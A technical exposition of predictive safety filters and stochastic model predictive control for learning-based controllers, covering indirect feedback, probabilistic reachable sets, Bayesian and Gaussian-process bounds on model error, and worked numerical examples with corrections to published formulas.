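Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues (2015), in *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, trace the problem to the fact that the probability of a violation depends on both the current state and the time remaining. At step k, a plan can meet the limit two steps ahead with a probability of 98%, averaged over two unknown disturbances. At step k+1, one of these disturbances has happened. If it was large, the same plan's probability of meeting the limit, given the new state, can be far below 98%.

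### The PMPSC optimisation

PMPSC plans for a nominal state that the noise never affects. At the beginning, the filter sets z(0) = x(0). At each step k, it receives the measured state x(k) and the learned input u_L(k), and it has z(k) in memory from the step before. It then searches for the nominal plan that minimises

‖u_L(k) − v(0|k) − K(x(k) − z(0|k))‖

subject to five conditions:

- The plan starts from the stored nominal state: z(0|k) = z(k).
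- It follows the noise-free model: z(i+1|k) = Az(i|k) + Bv(i|k) for i = 0, …, N−1.
- Each z(i|k) lies in X tightened by R_x, a PRS at level p_x.
- Each v(i|k) lies in U tightened by the corrections Ke for all errors e in R_u, a PRS at level p_u.
- The plan ends in the terminal set: z(N|k) is in Z_f.

As in the robust filter, the terminal set and its controller κ_f respect the tightened limits. The machine receives

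u(k) = v(0|k) + K(x(k) − z(k))

and the filter stores z(k+1) = z(1|k) for the next step. The nominal state thus always continues from its own prediction, and the filter never resets it to the measured state.

The correction K(x(k) − z(k)) is already known when the filter solves this problem, so the problem is the same as for the exact filter, applied to the nominal system with u_L(k) − K(x(k) − z(k)) in place of the learned input. If the limits are linear, it is a quadratic program about the same size as one without noise.

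In the scalar example, the limits are |z| ≤ 0.73 and |v| ≤ 0.17, the latter because the correction has a radius of 0.13 at the 98% level. A nominal state with v = 0 stays where it is, so the whole interval |z| ≤ 0.73 can serve as the terminal set. Suppose that z is 0.4 and the measured state is 0.5. The error is then 0.1 and the correction is −0.05. If the learner proposes 0.1, the filter needs v = 0.15, which is within the limits, so it applies the learned input unchanged. If the learner proposes 0.2, the filter needs v = 0.25, which is too large, so it uses the largest permitted v, 0.17, and applies an input of 0.12.

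The large disturbance no longer makes the problem infeasible. If z is 0.7 and the state jumps to 1.15, the plan still starts at 0.7, and v = 0 at every step satisfies all five conditions. The same holds for any measured state, because the measured state appears only in the distance that the filter minimises.

The robust filter of 2018 could choose its starting point, as long as the error stayed in the invariant set Ω. PMPSC cannot allow this because a PRS has a weaker guarantee, which covers only an error that starts at zero at step 0 and then follows its linear equation. In the scalar example without the input limit, suppose the learner always pushes outwards. A filter that could choose z freely within the PRS would stay closest to the learner's proposed input by placing the error at the edge of the PRS at every step. The next state would then exceed 1 with probability 9%, as found earlier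 for an error that starts at the edge, instead of the permitted 2%.

### Why the certificate holds

Wabersich and colleagues' main theorem shows that if the optimisation has a solution at the first step, it has one at every later step, and both chance constraints hold at every step, however bad the learned inputs are. The proof combines a fact about the error with a fact about the plan.

The error evolves linearly whatever the filter plans. As in the robust filter, the planned input v(0|k) cancels, which leaves e(k+1) = (A + BK)e(k) + w(k). Since e(0) = 0, the error at step k is a fixed weighted sum of the disturbances up to that point:

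e(k) = w(k−1) + (A + BK)w(k−2) + … + (A + BK)ᵏ⁻¹w(0)

The learner and the optimiser do not affect this sum. The engineer computed the two PRSs for this same process, so e(k) lies in R_x with probability at least p_x and in R_u with probability at least p_u. If z were reset to the measured state even once, the equation would no longer hold.

The plan can always continue. As with the exact filter, removing the old plan's first input and adding one input from the terminal controller at the end gives a solution at the next step. This shifted plan starts at z(1|k), where the next optimisation has to start. For the exact filter, these two points coincided because the model was perfect and nothing disturbed the machine. Here they coincide because the filter calculates the nominal state itself. The remaining conditions hold for the same reasons as before.

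The nominal state z(k) lies within the tightened limits at every step, for every possible sequence of disturbances. The true state x(k) = z(k) + e(k) is therefore in X whenever e(k) is in R_x. Since e(k) is in R_x with probability at least p_x, the state satisfies its chance constraint. The same reasoning with R_u shows that the input satisfies its chance constraint. In the full scheme, w also contains the error of the learned model, so the PRSs must be large enough to account for it.

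Hewing and colleagues use the same starting rule for stochastic MPC in general and call it indirect feedback. Their proof does not require the disturbances to be independent, identically distributed or unimodal, as long as the engineer can compute a set that contains the error with the required probability at each step. In their simulation of a four-room building, the disturbance is the outside temperature, which is strongly correlated from hour to hour. Each room has to stay between 20 and 23.5 °C with a probability of 90%. Because the tightening varies from hour to hour, the limits can be less strict than with one set for all steps.

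A chance constraint on the input allows the filter to exceed the input limit occasionally, but a motor cannot exceed its physical maximum. Hewing and colleagues note that an engineer can impose an input limit with probability one, but that this is generally achievable only if the disturbances are bounded.

### A learner that reacts to the noise

The proof treats the nominal state z(k) as harmless, even though it is not fixed in advance. The learner observes the measured state, which contains all past noise, and its proposals shape the nominal inputs. The nominal state is therefore random and can be correlated with the error. A learner might seem able to defeat the certificate by moving the nominal state towards a limit just when the error points the same way.

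Such a learner can raise the risk, but not above the permitted level. In the scalar example, if z is always at 0.73, the state exceeds 1 only when the error is above 0.27, which has a probability of at most 1%. If the learner could foresee the sign of each error and always kept z at the limit on that side, the state would leave the interval whenever the error was larger than 0.27 in either direction, which has a probability of up to 2%. The learner can't raise the risk further, because an error of 0.27 or less in either direction keeps the state inside the interval for every permitted z.

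The argument holds even if z and e are dependent, but z must stay within the tightened limits with certainty, which is why recursive feasibility matters so much. If z left these limits in 1% of cases, the guaranteed probability would fall from 98% to 97%. It also holds only if the learner can influence z but not the distribution of the disturbances.

### The price of indirect feedback

Since the measured state affects only the cost, the filter does not become stricter when the machine is in a more dangerous state. With z = 0.7 again and a measured state of 1.15, the correction is −0.225. If the learner proposes moving further out, the filter allows the remaining 0.03 of nominal room and applies −0.19, so the next state is 0.96 before noise. Full braking would have brought it to 0.85. The certificate allows this because its 98% probability is averaged over all the noise since step 0, not conditioned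 on the current state.

The filter can also be too strict. If z is 0.7 but noise has moved the true state to 0.5, the learner can reach at most 0.63 before noise. A plan that started at the measured state would allow 0.77.

Hewing and colleagues measured how much indirect feedback reduces performance, using a simulated point mass. The velocity had to stay within 3 with a probability of 80%, so the nominal velocity had to stay within 1.47. Each of three controllers had to bring the mass from position 10 to zero and hold it there against Gaussian noise, in 1,000 runs of 100 steps. The first used no feedback from the measured state except the correction Ke. The second used indirect feedback. The third used direct feedback, restarting the plan at the measured state whenever this was feasible and otherwise continuing from the prediction.

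A repeat of the test used a model that assumed the input had five times its real effect. This test also included a controller with indirect feedback and soft constraints. Its cost function penalises any predicted average state, calculated from the measured state, that lies outside the tightened limits.

| Controller | Cost, correct model | Highest violation rate at any step | Cost, wrong model | Highest violation rate at any step |
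|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 10.4 | 10.3% | 130 | 21.7% |
| Indirect feedback | 7.8 | 8.0% | 91 | 19.8% |
| Indirect feedback with soft constraints | not tested | not tested | 117 | 11.3% |
| Direct feedback | 7.7 | 6.9% | 146 | 11.0% |

With a correct model, indirect feedback performs almost as well as direct feedback. With the wrong model, it has the lowest cost but violates the limit nearly twice as often as direct feedback and about as often as no feedback. (At 1,000 runs, a rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so 19.8% and 21.7% are hard to tell apart.) The soft constraints remove most of this disadvantage, and the proof still holds because they change only the cost.

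These results are better than we should expect from a safety filter. In the experiment, the cost function penalised large positions and velocities, so feedback through the cost moved the machine towards the safe region. In PMPSC, the cost is the distance to the learned input, so apart from the correction Ke, the measured state makes the machine safer only if the learner responds to it sensibly. A soft constraint would therefore be a natural addition to PMPSC, although the filter would then sometimes change learned inputs that the certificate allows.

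### Bounded noise and recovery modes

Other methods keep the measured state in the constraints but have other drawbacks. One group assumes that the disturbance is bounded. The standard version combines worst-case and probabilistic predictions. For a state l steps ahead, it allows for the worst possible values of l−1 disturbances and treats only the remaining one as random. The shifted and corrected plan then stays feasible whatever happens in the next step.

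This can be restrictive. In the scalar example with noise truncated at 0.3, the limit on the nominal state falls from 0.77 one step ahead to 0.62 two steps ahead, and towards 0.47 at later steps. Every plan must therefore bring the nominal state back towards the centre, even if staying near the limit would be safe enough.

Lorenzen and colleagues separate two requirements that this method treats as one, that some feasible plan exists at the next step and that the shifted plan remains feasible. The controller needs only the first to keep operating. They guarantee it by adding a constraint on the first step alone, which requires the next nominal state to lie in a robust controlled invariant set, with a margin for every possible disturbance. The designer separately sets the maximum probability that the shifted plan becomes infeasible. Setting it to zero gives the standard method. Higher values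 enlarge the set of states from which the controller can operate, but weaken the guarantees on average performance and speed of convergence, which rely on the shifted plan.

With this method, unlike PMPSC, the chance constraints hold given the current state and the input limits hold with certainty. Both properties depend on the noise bound. If the engineer invented that bound by truncating a Gaussian distribution, a disturbance beyond it can leave the controller without a plan.

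A recovery mode specifies what the controller does if the optimisation fails. For example, the direct-feedback controller in the experiment above falls back on the predicted nominal state. Hewing and colleagues observe that controllers with recovery modes usually lose the strict guarantee on the chance constraints. The direct-feedback controller keeps the guarantee, but only if the noise is independent, identically distributed and unimodal and the reachable sets are symmetric. Li, Li and He (2021), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems with Unbounded Additive Uncertainties*, add that such a controller has to solve two optimisation problems to decide which starting point to use.

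Their own method lets the optimiser choose the starting point anywhere within a probabilistic tube around the measured state, much as the robust filter does. To make this safe, they build the tube from worst-case sums of disturbances within a confidence region, so in the scalar example its radius would approach 0.47 instead of 0.27. Feasibility at later steps is still only probabilistic because a large disturbance can put every permitted starting point out of reach, so they soften the constraint on the starting point. Their formula for Gaussian noise also needs correcting before use because it applies a one-sided quantile to a two-sided interval. An interval meant to contain a scalar disturbance with 98% probability contains it with only 96%.

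### Discounting later violations

Yan and colleagues change the safety requirement itself. Instead of limiting the probability of a violation at each step, they limit a weighted sum over all steps:

Σ γᵏ Pr(‖Cx(k)‖ ≥ t) ≤ e, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The matrix C selects the constrained quantities, t is their limit, e is the permitted total (a fixed number here, not the error), and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Each plan starts at the measured state, and the method requires only the mean and covariance of the noise.

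To keep the problem feasible, the controller recalculates the permitted total ε(k) at every step. It shifts the previous plan, corrects it for the disturbance that has just occurred, and uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the discounted sum that the corrected plan achieves. This bound becomes the new ε(k), so at least one plan, the corrected one, always meets it, even after an extreme disturbance.

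A permitted total that adapts to bad luck might seem worthless, but it cannot keep growing without consequence. Yan and colleagues show that, on average,

γ E[ε(k+1)] ≤ ε(k) − ‖Cx(k)‖²/t²

Each step uses up part of the total. By Chebyshev's inequality, the expected value of the last term is at least the probability of a violation at step k. Summing these inequalities over all steps, with each step discounted, shows that the discounted sum of violation probabilities is at most ε(0). The original requirement therefore holds if the controller starts with ε(0) = e.

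In their example, γ is 0.9 and the permitted total is 3.5, while a machine that violated the limit at every step would reach the maximum of 10. The sum came to about 0.83 in 1,000 simulated runs, a gap that Yan and colleagues attribute to Chebyshev's inequality. For a safety filter, the discounting is a worse drawback than this conservatism. With γ = 0.9, a machine that violated its limit at every step from the 60th onwards would add less than 0.02 to the sum. The requirement suits tasks where the near future matters most, but it offers little protection to a learner that runs for a long time.

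### Starting between the measurement and the prediction

The measured state is the better starting point when it is feasible, and the predicted nominal state always is. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint*, let the optimiser choose any point on the line between them:

z(0|k) = (1 − λ)x(k) + λz(1|k−1), with λ between 0 and 1

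With λ = 1, the plan starts where a PMPSC plan would, so a solution always exists. Smaller values give the measurement more weight. The choice of λ is part of a single quadratic program, which avoids solving two problems and switching between them.

The short proof for PMPSC no longer applies because the error stops following a fixed linear equation once λ depends on the measurement. Köhler and Zeilinger prove separately that the chance constraints hold in operation, and describe this proof as their main technical contribution. The controller in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control* has its own performance cost, so an engineer who wanted to use the idea in a safety filter would have to check that the proof still holds when the cost is the distance to an arbitrary learned input.

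*Data-driven Stochastic Output-Feedback Predictive Control* (2022) applies interpolation to machines whose state cannot be fully measured. Its controller predicts from recorded trajectories and treats the starting point of each plan as a random variable instead of a known state.

*Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (Teutsch and Leibold, 2026) also works from recorded inputs and outputs. It allows unbounded disturbances, provided extreme values are at least as rare as under some Gaussian distribution. The controller combines direct and indirect feedback, and its chance constraints hold conditional on the most recent measured state from which the problem was feasible. The guarantee therefore reflects recent measurements most of the time, but after a large disturbance it refers to an older state until a plan from a new measurement is feasible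 again.

This scheme can use an estimated model, but it requires a bound on the model's error. Teutsch and Leibold assume that the machine's true parameters lie in a known bounded set, and that a single feedback gain stabilises every machine with parameters in that set. When the noise in the recorded data is unbounded, no bounded set is certain to contain the true parameters, so they suggest using a confidence set.

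## Learning the model and bounding its error by Bayesian regression

PMPSC requires a nominal model, given by the matrices A and B, and a bound on how far the true dynamics can depart from it. The scalar example has so far assumed that the model is exact. In practice, an engineer estimates A and B from recorded data, always with some error. This error requires a second tube, in addition to the one for the noise. Wabersich and colleagues obtain both the model and the error bound from Bayesian linear regression.

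### The posterior and the credible set

The method assumes that the machine is linear with unknown coefficients:

x(k+1) = θᵀφ(k) + w_s(k), with φ(k) = (x(k), u(k))

The vector φ stacks the n state variables and the m inputs. Each column θ_i of the matrix θ holds the coefficients that predict the i-th state variable. The noise w_s is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ and is independent across time steps and state variables.

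Before seeing any data, the engineer gives each column a prior distribution, which is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance V_i. A large V_i expresses little prior knowledge. The data consist of recorded vectors φ_j and the value y_ij that the i-th state variable took one step later. Both the prior and the likelihood of the data are exponentials of quadratic functions of θ_i. Their product has the same form, so the posterior is Gaussian too. Its precision (the inverse of its covariance) and its mean are

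C_i = V_i⁻¹ + (1/σ²) Σ_j φ_j φ_jᵀ

m_i = C_i⁻¹ (1/σ²) Σ_j φ_j y_ij

Every measurement adds to the precision, and it adds more when the state and input are large compared with the noise. The posterior mean m_i is a least-squares fit that the prior pulls slightly towards zero. The nominal model uses these means as its coefficients, so the i-th row of [A B] is m_iᵀ.

In the scalar example, θ consists of two numbers, a and b, whose true values are both 1. Suppose the engineer has 660 recorded transitions, in which x and u are uncorrelated and have root-mean-square values of 0.5 and 0.2. The data give a precision of 660 × 0.25/0.01 = 16,500 for a and 660 × 0.04/0.01 = 2,640 for b. A prior variance of 10, the value in the car simulation, adds 0.1 to each. The posterior standard deviations are then 0.0078 for a and 0.0195 for b. For simplicity, suppose also that both posterior means are exactly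 1.

The credible set contains all coefficients that are close enough to the posterior mean:

Σ_i (θ_i − m_i)ᵀ C_i (θ_i − m_i) ≤ c

This set is constructed in the same way as the Gaussian PRS, but for coefficients instead of errors. If c is the p_θ-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n(n + m) degrees of freedom, the set contains the true θ with posterior probability p_θ, provided the prior and the linear form are right. For the scalar example at 99%, c is 9.21, and the set is an ellipse that extends 0.024 from the mean in the direction of a and 0.059 in the direction of b. The car has 48 coefficients, which raises c to about 74.

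The posterior, like Gaussian noise, has unbounded support. PMPSC truncates it to the credible set and counts the probability outside the set, 1 − p_θ, toward the permitted risk.

*Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) obtains such a set using ordinary regression with confidence bounds instead of Bayesian regression. It also estimates the covariance of the Gaussian noise, which PMPSC assumes is known. Its filter then solves a robust optimisation problem that accounts for the uncertainty in both estimates.

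### From the credible set to the model-error set

Let M be the matrix with columns m_i. The model error at state x and input u is

w_θ(x, u) = (θ − M)ᵀφ

Its size depends on both the coefficients and the point (x, u). PMPSC needs one set W_θ that contains this error for all coefficients in the credible set and all states and inputs in an outer region X_o × U_o, which must be larger than X × U. Wabersich and colleagues compute it in three steps:

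1. Find the principal axes of the credible ellipsoid. Each eigenvector of the precision matrix gives the direction of an axis, and its eigenvalue λ gives the half-length √(c/λ).
2. Enclose the ellipsoid in a polytope. The end points of the axes are the corners of a polytope inside the ellipsoid. In d dimensions, stretching this polytope by √d makes it large enough to contain the whole ellipsoid. Here d = n(n + m), the number of coefficients.
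3. Find the largest error. For a fixed point (x, u), the size of the error is a convex function of θ, so it is largest at a corner of the polytope. For fixed θ, it is a convex function of (x, u), so it is largest at a corner of the outer region, if that region is a box. Checking all pairs of corners gives the maximum w_max, and W_θ is the ball of radius w_max.

The scalar example uses the outer region |x| ≤ 1.5 and |u| ≤ 0.6, with the input limit |u| ≤ 0.3 from the previous section. After stretching by √2, the polytope has corners at which a is wrong by 0.033 or b is wrong by 0.083. The first causes an error of up to 0.033 × 1.5 = 0.05 and the second an error of up to 0.083 × 0.6 = 0.05, so w_max is 0.05. For the car, the polytope has 96 corners and the outer region has 256, which makes about 25,000 pairs, few enough to compute easily.

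The engineer can also bound the error without the polytope. For a fixed φ, the largest error over the credible ellipsoid is √(c φᵀC_i⁻¹φ), for whichever i makes it largest. They only have to evaluate this at the corners of the outer region. In the scalar example, the result is also 0.05. With more state variables, the polytope's bound is at least √n times as large as the exact one, which for the car is a factor of at least 2.4.

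The formulas for this part of the design in the 2019 text need several corrections:

- The credible set lacks the posterior mean, so it is centred on zero. In the scalar example, the set would exclude the true coefficients, and the computed model error would be about 2 instead of 0.05. An engineer would probably notice.
- The text calls the matrix C the posterior covariance, but it is the precision. The formula for the ellipsoid is right to use C itself. Someone who trusted the label and inverted C would get a set that grows with more data.
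- The formula for w_max stretches the polytope by √2, although the preceding paragraph correctly derives √(n² + mn). The two agree only for one state and one input. For the car, the correct factor is √48, or about 6.9. With √2, w_max could be as little as half the true worst error, and the tube would be too small without any visible sign of it.
- The polytope has only one end of each axis as a corner, where it needs both. This does not change w_max, since opposite ends give errors of the same size.
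- The data matrix has one measurement per row, but the formula for C requires one per column. Schoellig and colleagues print the regression formulas with consistent dimensions.

### States outside the outer region

A linear model's error can grow without limit as the state grows. If a is wrong by 0.03, the error is 0.045 at x = 1.5 but 30 at x = 1,000. Gaussian noise can in principle carry the state anywhere, so no bounded set contains the error for all possible states unless the model is exactly right. The certificate needs such a set because its proof covers every possible sequence of disturbances. Wabersich and colleagues therefore assume that the error also stays within W_θ outside the outer region, and call this a practical assumption.

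The assumption is false for a linear machine, but this matters little if the outer region is large enough. In the scalar example, the nominal state will turn out to stay within 0.60, so the state can reach 1.5 only if the total error exceeds 0.90. Until the state leaves the region, model error contributes at most 0.10, so accumulated noise would have to contribute at least 0.80, which is almost seven standard deviations. The probability of this is below five in a trillion per step, and below five in a million over a million steps. For any run of known length, an engineer could drop the assumption and add the probability for the whole run to the permitted risk.

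A larger outer region lowers this probability but increases w_max in proportion. It also lets errors at remote states, which the machine almost never visits, determine the size of the tube everywhere. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) avoids a single bound of this kind by accounting for how the uncertainty varies with the state and input.

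### A robust invariant set for the model error

Unlike noise, model error may not cancel over time, because the same wrong coefficients apply at every step. PMPSC therefore treats the model error as a bounded disturbance that can take its worst-case value at every step, and searches for a robust invariant set.

Let A_K again stand for A + BK. The set is an ellipsoid, eᵀPe ≤ α. The engineer chooses its shape P in advance, for instance from the cost function of the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method for computing the gain K, and then only has to find the size α. Invariance requires A_K e + w to lie in the set for every e in it and every w in W_θ.

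This condition covers infinitely many pairs of e and w, so no computer can check it pair by pair. A sufficient condition replaces it with two non-negative numbers, τ₀ and τ₁, such that

(A_K e + w)ᵀP(A_K e + w) ≤ τ₀ eᵀPe + τ₁ wᵀw/w_max² for all e and w

τ₀α + τ₁ ≤ α

Inside the two sets, eᵀPe is at most α and wᵀw/w_max² is at most 1. The right side of the first inequality is then at most τ₀α + τ₁, and the second inequality makes this at most α. The first inequality compares two quadratic functions, so it is equivalent to a condition on the eigenvalues of one matrix. For a fixed α, finding τ₀ and τ₁ is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve.

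If α is also unknown, the second inequality contains the product of τ₀ and α, and the problem is no longer a semidefinite program. But if some α works, every larger α works with the same τ₀ and τ₁. The engineer can therefore find the smallest α by bisection, testing whether the program has a solution at each trial value and halving the interval accordingly until it is small enough.

For one state variable, this gives the exact answer. With A_K = 0.5, P = 1 and w_max = 0.05, the smallest α is 0.01, with τ₀ = 0.5 and τ₁ = 0.005. The radius is √0.01 = 0.1, which matches the worst-case sum 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). With several state variables, the set is usually larger than necessary because its shape is fixed beforehand.

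### Adding the two tubes

The error equation is linear, so the error splits into a part from the model and a part from the noise, e = e_m + e_s, both of which start at zero:

e_m(k+1) = A_K e_m(k) + w_θ(k)

e_s(k+1) = A_K e_s(k) + w_s(k)

Let E be the robust invariant set for e_m, and R_s a PRS for e_s at level p_s. The combined tube is the set of all sums of a point in E and a point in R_s. Wabersich and colleagues state in a lemma that this tube is a PRS for the total error at level p_θ · p_s.

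In the scalar example, E has radius 0.10. At p_s = 99%, R_s has radius 2.576 × 0.115 = 0.30. The combined tube has a radius of about 0.40, so the nominal state must stay within 0.60. With p_θ also at 99%, the guarantee's level is 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01%. When the model was exact, a 98% guarantee only required the nominal state to stay within 0.73.

The engineer can divide the risk differently. Raising p_θ to 99.6% and lowering p_s to 98.4% keeps the product just above 98% and shrinks the tube from 0.398 to 0.388. The gain is small because both radii change slowly with the probability.

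The lemma is correct, but its proof has a gap. The proof multiplies the probability that e_m(k) lies in E by the probability that e_s(k) lies in R_s, "due to independence". The two errors are not independent, because the model error depends on the state, and the state depends on all the past noise. For instance, if the true a is 1.03, the model error at each step is 0.03x(k). A run of positive noise then raises e_s directly and raises e_m through x.

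Replacing the statement about e_m with one about θ repairs the proof. If θ lies in the credible set, then w_θ(k) lies in W_θ at every step, regardless of the noise, and e_m never leaves E. So the total error lies in the tube whenever θ is in the credible set and e_s(k) is in R_s. The first condition depends only on θ, and the second depends only on the noise during operation, which is independent of θ and of the recorded data. The two events are therefore independent, and the product p_θ · p_s is valid. Wabersich and colleagues come close to this argument, since their definition assigns the probability p_θ to E being invariant, not to the position of e_m at a given step.

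A second repair does not assume independence. The probability that at least one of the two conditions fails is at most (1 − p_θ) + (1 − p_s), so both hold with probability at least p_θ + p_s − 1. In the example this gives 98% instead of 98.01%. This bound is lower than the product p_θ p_s by (1 − p_θ)(1 − p_s), which is negligible at the levels a safety certificate would use.

### How more data shrinks the tube

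If new measurements resemble the old ones, the posterior standard deviations fall with the square root of their number. The model part of the tube shrinks at the same rate, while the noise part stays as it is. For the scalar example, with both levels at 99%:

| Measurements | Largest model error | Model part of the tube | Noise part of the tube | Limit on the nominal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
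| 40 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 165 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 660 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2,640 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The first few hundred measurements provide most of the benefit. After about 2,600, even perfect knowledge of the model would add only 0.05 to the range of the nominal state.

The car simulation used a 30-second recording of 300 time steps. The resulting tube lowers the steering-angle limit only from 0.70 to 0.64 radians, but cuts the maximum acceleration of the nominal plan from 2 to 0.44 m/s². The printed speed limit rises from 19.8 to 19.97 m/s, which must be a mistake, because tightening cannot raise a limit. Wabersich and colleagues also computed the tightening for different numbers of measurements, to show how more data would give the learner more room to explore.

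The variety of the measurements matters more than their number. Suppose every recorded input followed the rule u = −0.5x. The next state would then be (a − 0.5b)x plus noise, so the data would determine a − 0.5b very precisely but not a and b separately. The credible ellipse would remain as wide as the prior in one direction, however many measurements were collected. Recordings made under a fixed controller have this defect. *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints* (2026), which treats unknown linear systems with unbounded noise, mentions the common remedy of adding small random perturbations to the inputs. Its own analysis relies on a known lower limit on the noise variance to keep the data varied enough.

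Schoellig and colleagues list criteria for choosing informative experiments, such as D-optimality, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid. In PMPSC, the ellipsoid's width in the direction that produces the worst error at a corner of the outer region determines the size of the tube, so minimising volume is not quite the right aim.

### Reusing data from operation

Wabersich and colleagues suggest recomputing the tubes with new measurements that the machine produces while the filter runs, but their theorem applies to tubes that are fixed before the run starts.

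The formulas for the posterior remain correct even though the learner chooses its inputs in response to earlier noise, because once x(k) and u(k) are known, the next state depends only on θ and on fresh noise. This does not guarantee that the posterior converges to the true parameters. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives explicit conditions under which it does, for data from a feedback loop and a countably infinite set of candidate parameters.

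The proof that multiplies p_θ and p_s fails because, given the new data, its two events are no longer independent and the past noise no longer has its original distribution. If the state came out higher than the model predicted, then either a is larger than expected or the noise was positive. The new data therefore tie θ to the past noise, which is still part of e_s(k).

The weaker bound p_θ + p_s − 1 still holds, because it doesn't require independence. Suppose the engineer keeps A, B and K, lets the nominal state continue, and recomputes only the model-error set, measuring the error against the old A and B. Averaged over all possible runs, the new credible set excludes θ with probability at most 1 − p_θ, and e_s(k) lies outside R_s with probability at most 1 − p_s. If the new credible set contains θ, the new error bound also applies to all earlier steps, since it covers every state and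 input in the outer region, so the model part of the error has been inside the smaller invariant set from the beginning. The engineer should adopt the new tube only if it lies inside the old one, so that the last plan still meets the limits.

Changing A and B during a run is harder. The old model produced the nominal state, so the current error is not what the new equations would have generated from zero. Resetting the nominal state to the measured one would fix this, but could again leave the filter without a feasible plan. The best time to update A and B is between training episodes, when the machine returns to a known starting state. The next episode then counts as a new run with more recorded data, and the original theorem applies to it with the full level p_θ · p_s.

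### Gaussian processes

Linear regression requires the engineer to choose the form of the dynamics. A Gaussian process (GP) instead places a prior directly on functions. It assumes that the values of the unknown function f at any finite number of points are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(z, z') specifies the covariance between the values at the points z and z', each of which combines a state and an input. Typical kernels make this covariance high for nearby points, which expresses the belief that f is smooth. After N noisy measurements y, the posterior at a new point z is Gaussian with

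μ(z) = k_N(z)ᵀ(K_N + σ²I)⁻¹y

σ_N²(z) = k(z, z) − k_N(z)ᵀ(K_N + σ²I)⁻¹k_N(z)

Here K_N is the matrix of covariances between the measured points, and k_N(z) contains the covariances between z and each measured point. Bayesian linear regression is the special case in which the kernel is zᵀVz' for a prior covariance V.

At any single point, f lies within 2.6 posterior standard deviations of the mean with probability 99%, but a model-error set needs a bound that holds at all points of the outer region at once. In linear regression, the credible ellipsoid provides such a bound because the same few coefficients determine the error everywhere. For GPs, Wabersich and colleagues refer to two kinds of uniform bound, based on different assumptions about f.

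The Bayesian kind assumes that f is a random draw from the GP prior. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, lay a grid over a bounded region so that every point is within a distance τ of some grid point. Let M(τ) be the number of grid points this takes, and δ the permitted probability of failure. If each grid point may fail with probability δ/M(τ), all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. By the usual bound on Gaussian tails, a band of √β posterior standard deviations is wide enough for this, with

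β = 2 log(M(τ)/δ)

Between grid points, f and the posterior mean can change only as fast as their Lipschitz constants L_f and L_μ allow (a Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on a function's slope). The posterior standard deviation can change by at most some amount ω(τ). So with probability at least 1 − δ, for all z in the region,

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ √β σ_N(z) + (L_μ + L_f)τ + √β ω(τ)

A finer grid makes the last two terms as small as desired and barely increases the first. For two dimensions, a region with sides of length 3, a grid distance of 0.001 and δ = 1%, √β is 6.4. A grid ten times finer raises it to 7.1. For the eight states and inputs of the car, with the same side length and a grid distance of 0.001, it is about 12. The engineer can compute every quantity except L_f from the data and the kernel. L_f may come from a simple physical model. If it doesn't, Lederer and colleagues show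 how to derive a value from the prior that is valid with a chosen probability.

The other kind of bound treats f as fixed, and only the noise as random. It measures the complexity of f by a norm. Each kernel defines a space of functions that are weighted sums of kernel functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and functions that vary more sharply have a larger norm in this space. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, assume that the unknown model error g has a norm of at most B_g. With probability at least 1 − δ, g then lies everywhere within β_n posterior standard deviations of the mean, where

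β_n = B_g + 4λ√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ))

The number λ describes the size of the measurement noise, and γ_n is the largest amount of information that n measurements could provide about g. Computing γ_n exactly is intractable in general, but a greedy algorithm can approximate it. For many common kernels, γ_n grows more slowly than n.

Although the two assumptions lead to similar formulas, a function that satisfies the Bayesian one almost never satisfies the RKHS one, because for the usual kernels a random draw from the GP has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one. Lederer and colleagues regard the RKHS as too small a class of functions and its constants as too hard to calculate. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) argues instead that a fixed but unknown function is often the more appropriate description in control. A particular car has one set of dynamics,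 which gives this view some support. But a Bayesian probability can also describe an engineer's uncertainty about a fixed quantity, as it does for θ in PMPSC.

Some norm-based bounds have the advantage of explicitly allowing data from operation. The bound in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) remains valid when each measured point depends on all previous measurements. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) also uses the posterior standard deviation to decide when the controller should collect more data. In PMPSC, such a bound would ensure only that the error bound is valid with these data. The engineer would still need p_θ + p_s − 1 to combine the two tubes during a run.

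The main difficulty is knowing B_g. Measurements cannot certify it, because the function could have a narrow spike between the measured points that makes its norm arbitrarily large. An error in B_g also directly changes the error bound. With λ = 0.1, γ_n = 5 and δ = 1%, β_n is B_g + 1.3. An engineer who assumes a norm of 1 uses a band of 2.3 standard deviations, but if the norm is really 3, the theorem requires 4.3. *Event-triggered Control and Online Learning for Networked Systems under Computational Delays* (2026) describes tighter certified limits on the norm as an open problem. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) removes unnecessary slack from the error bound and covers several outputs at once, but its result excludes Gaussian noise.

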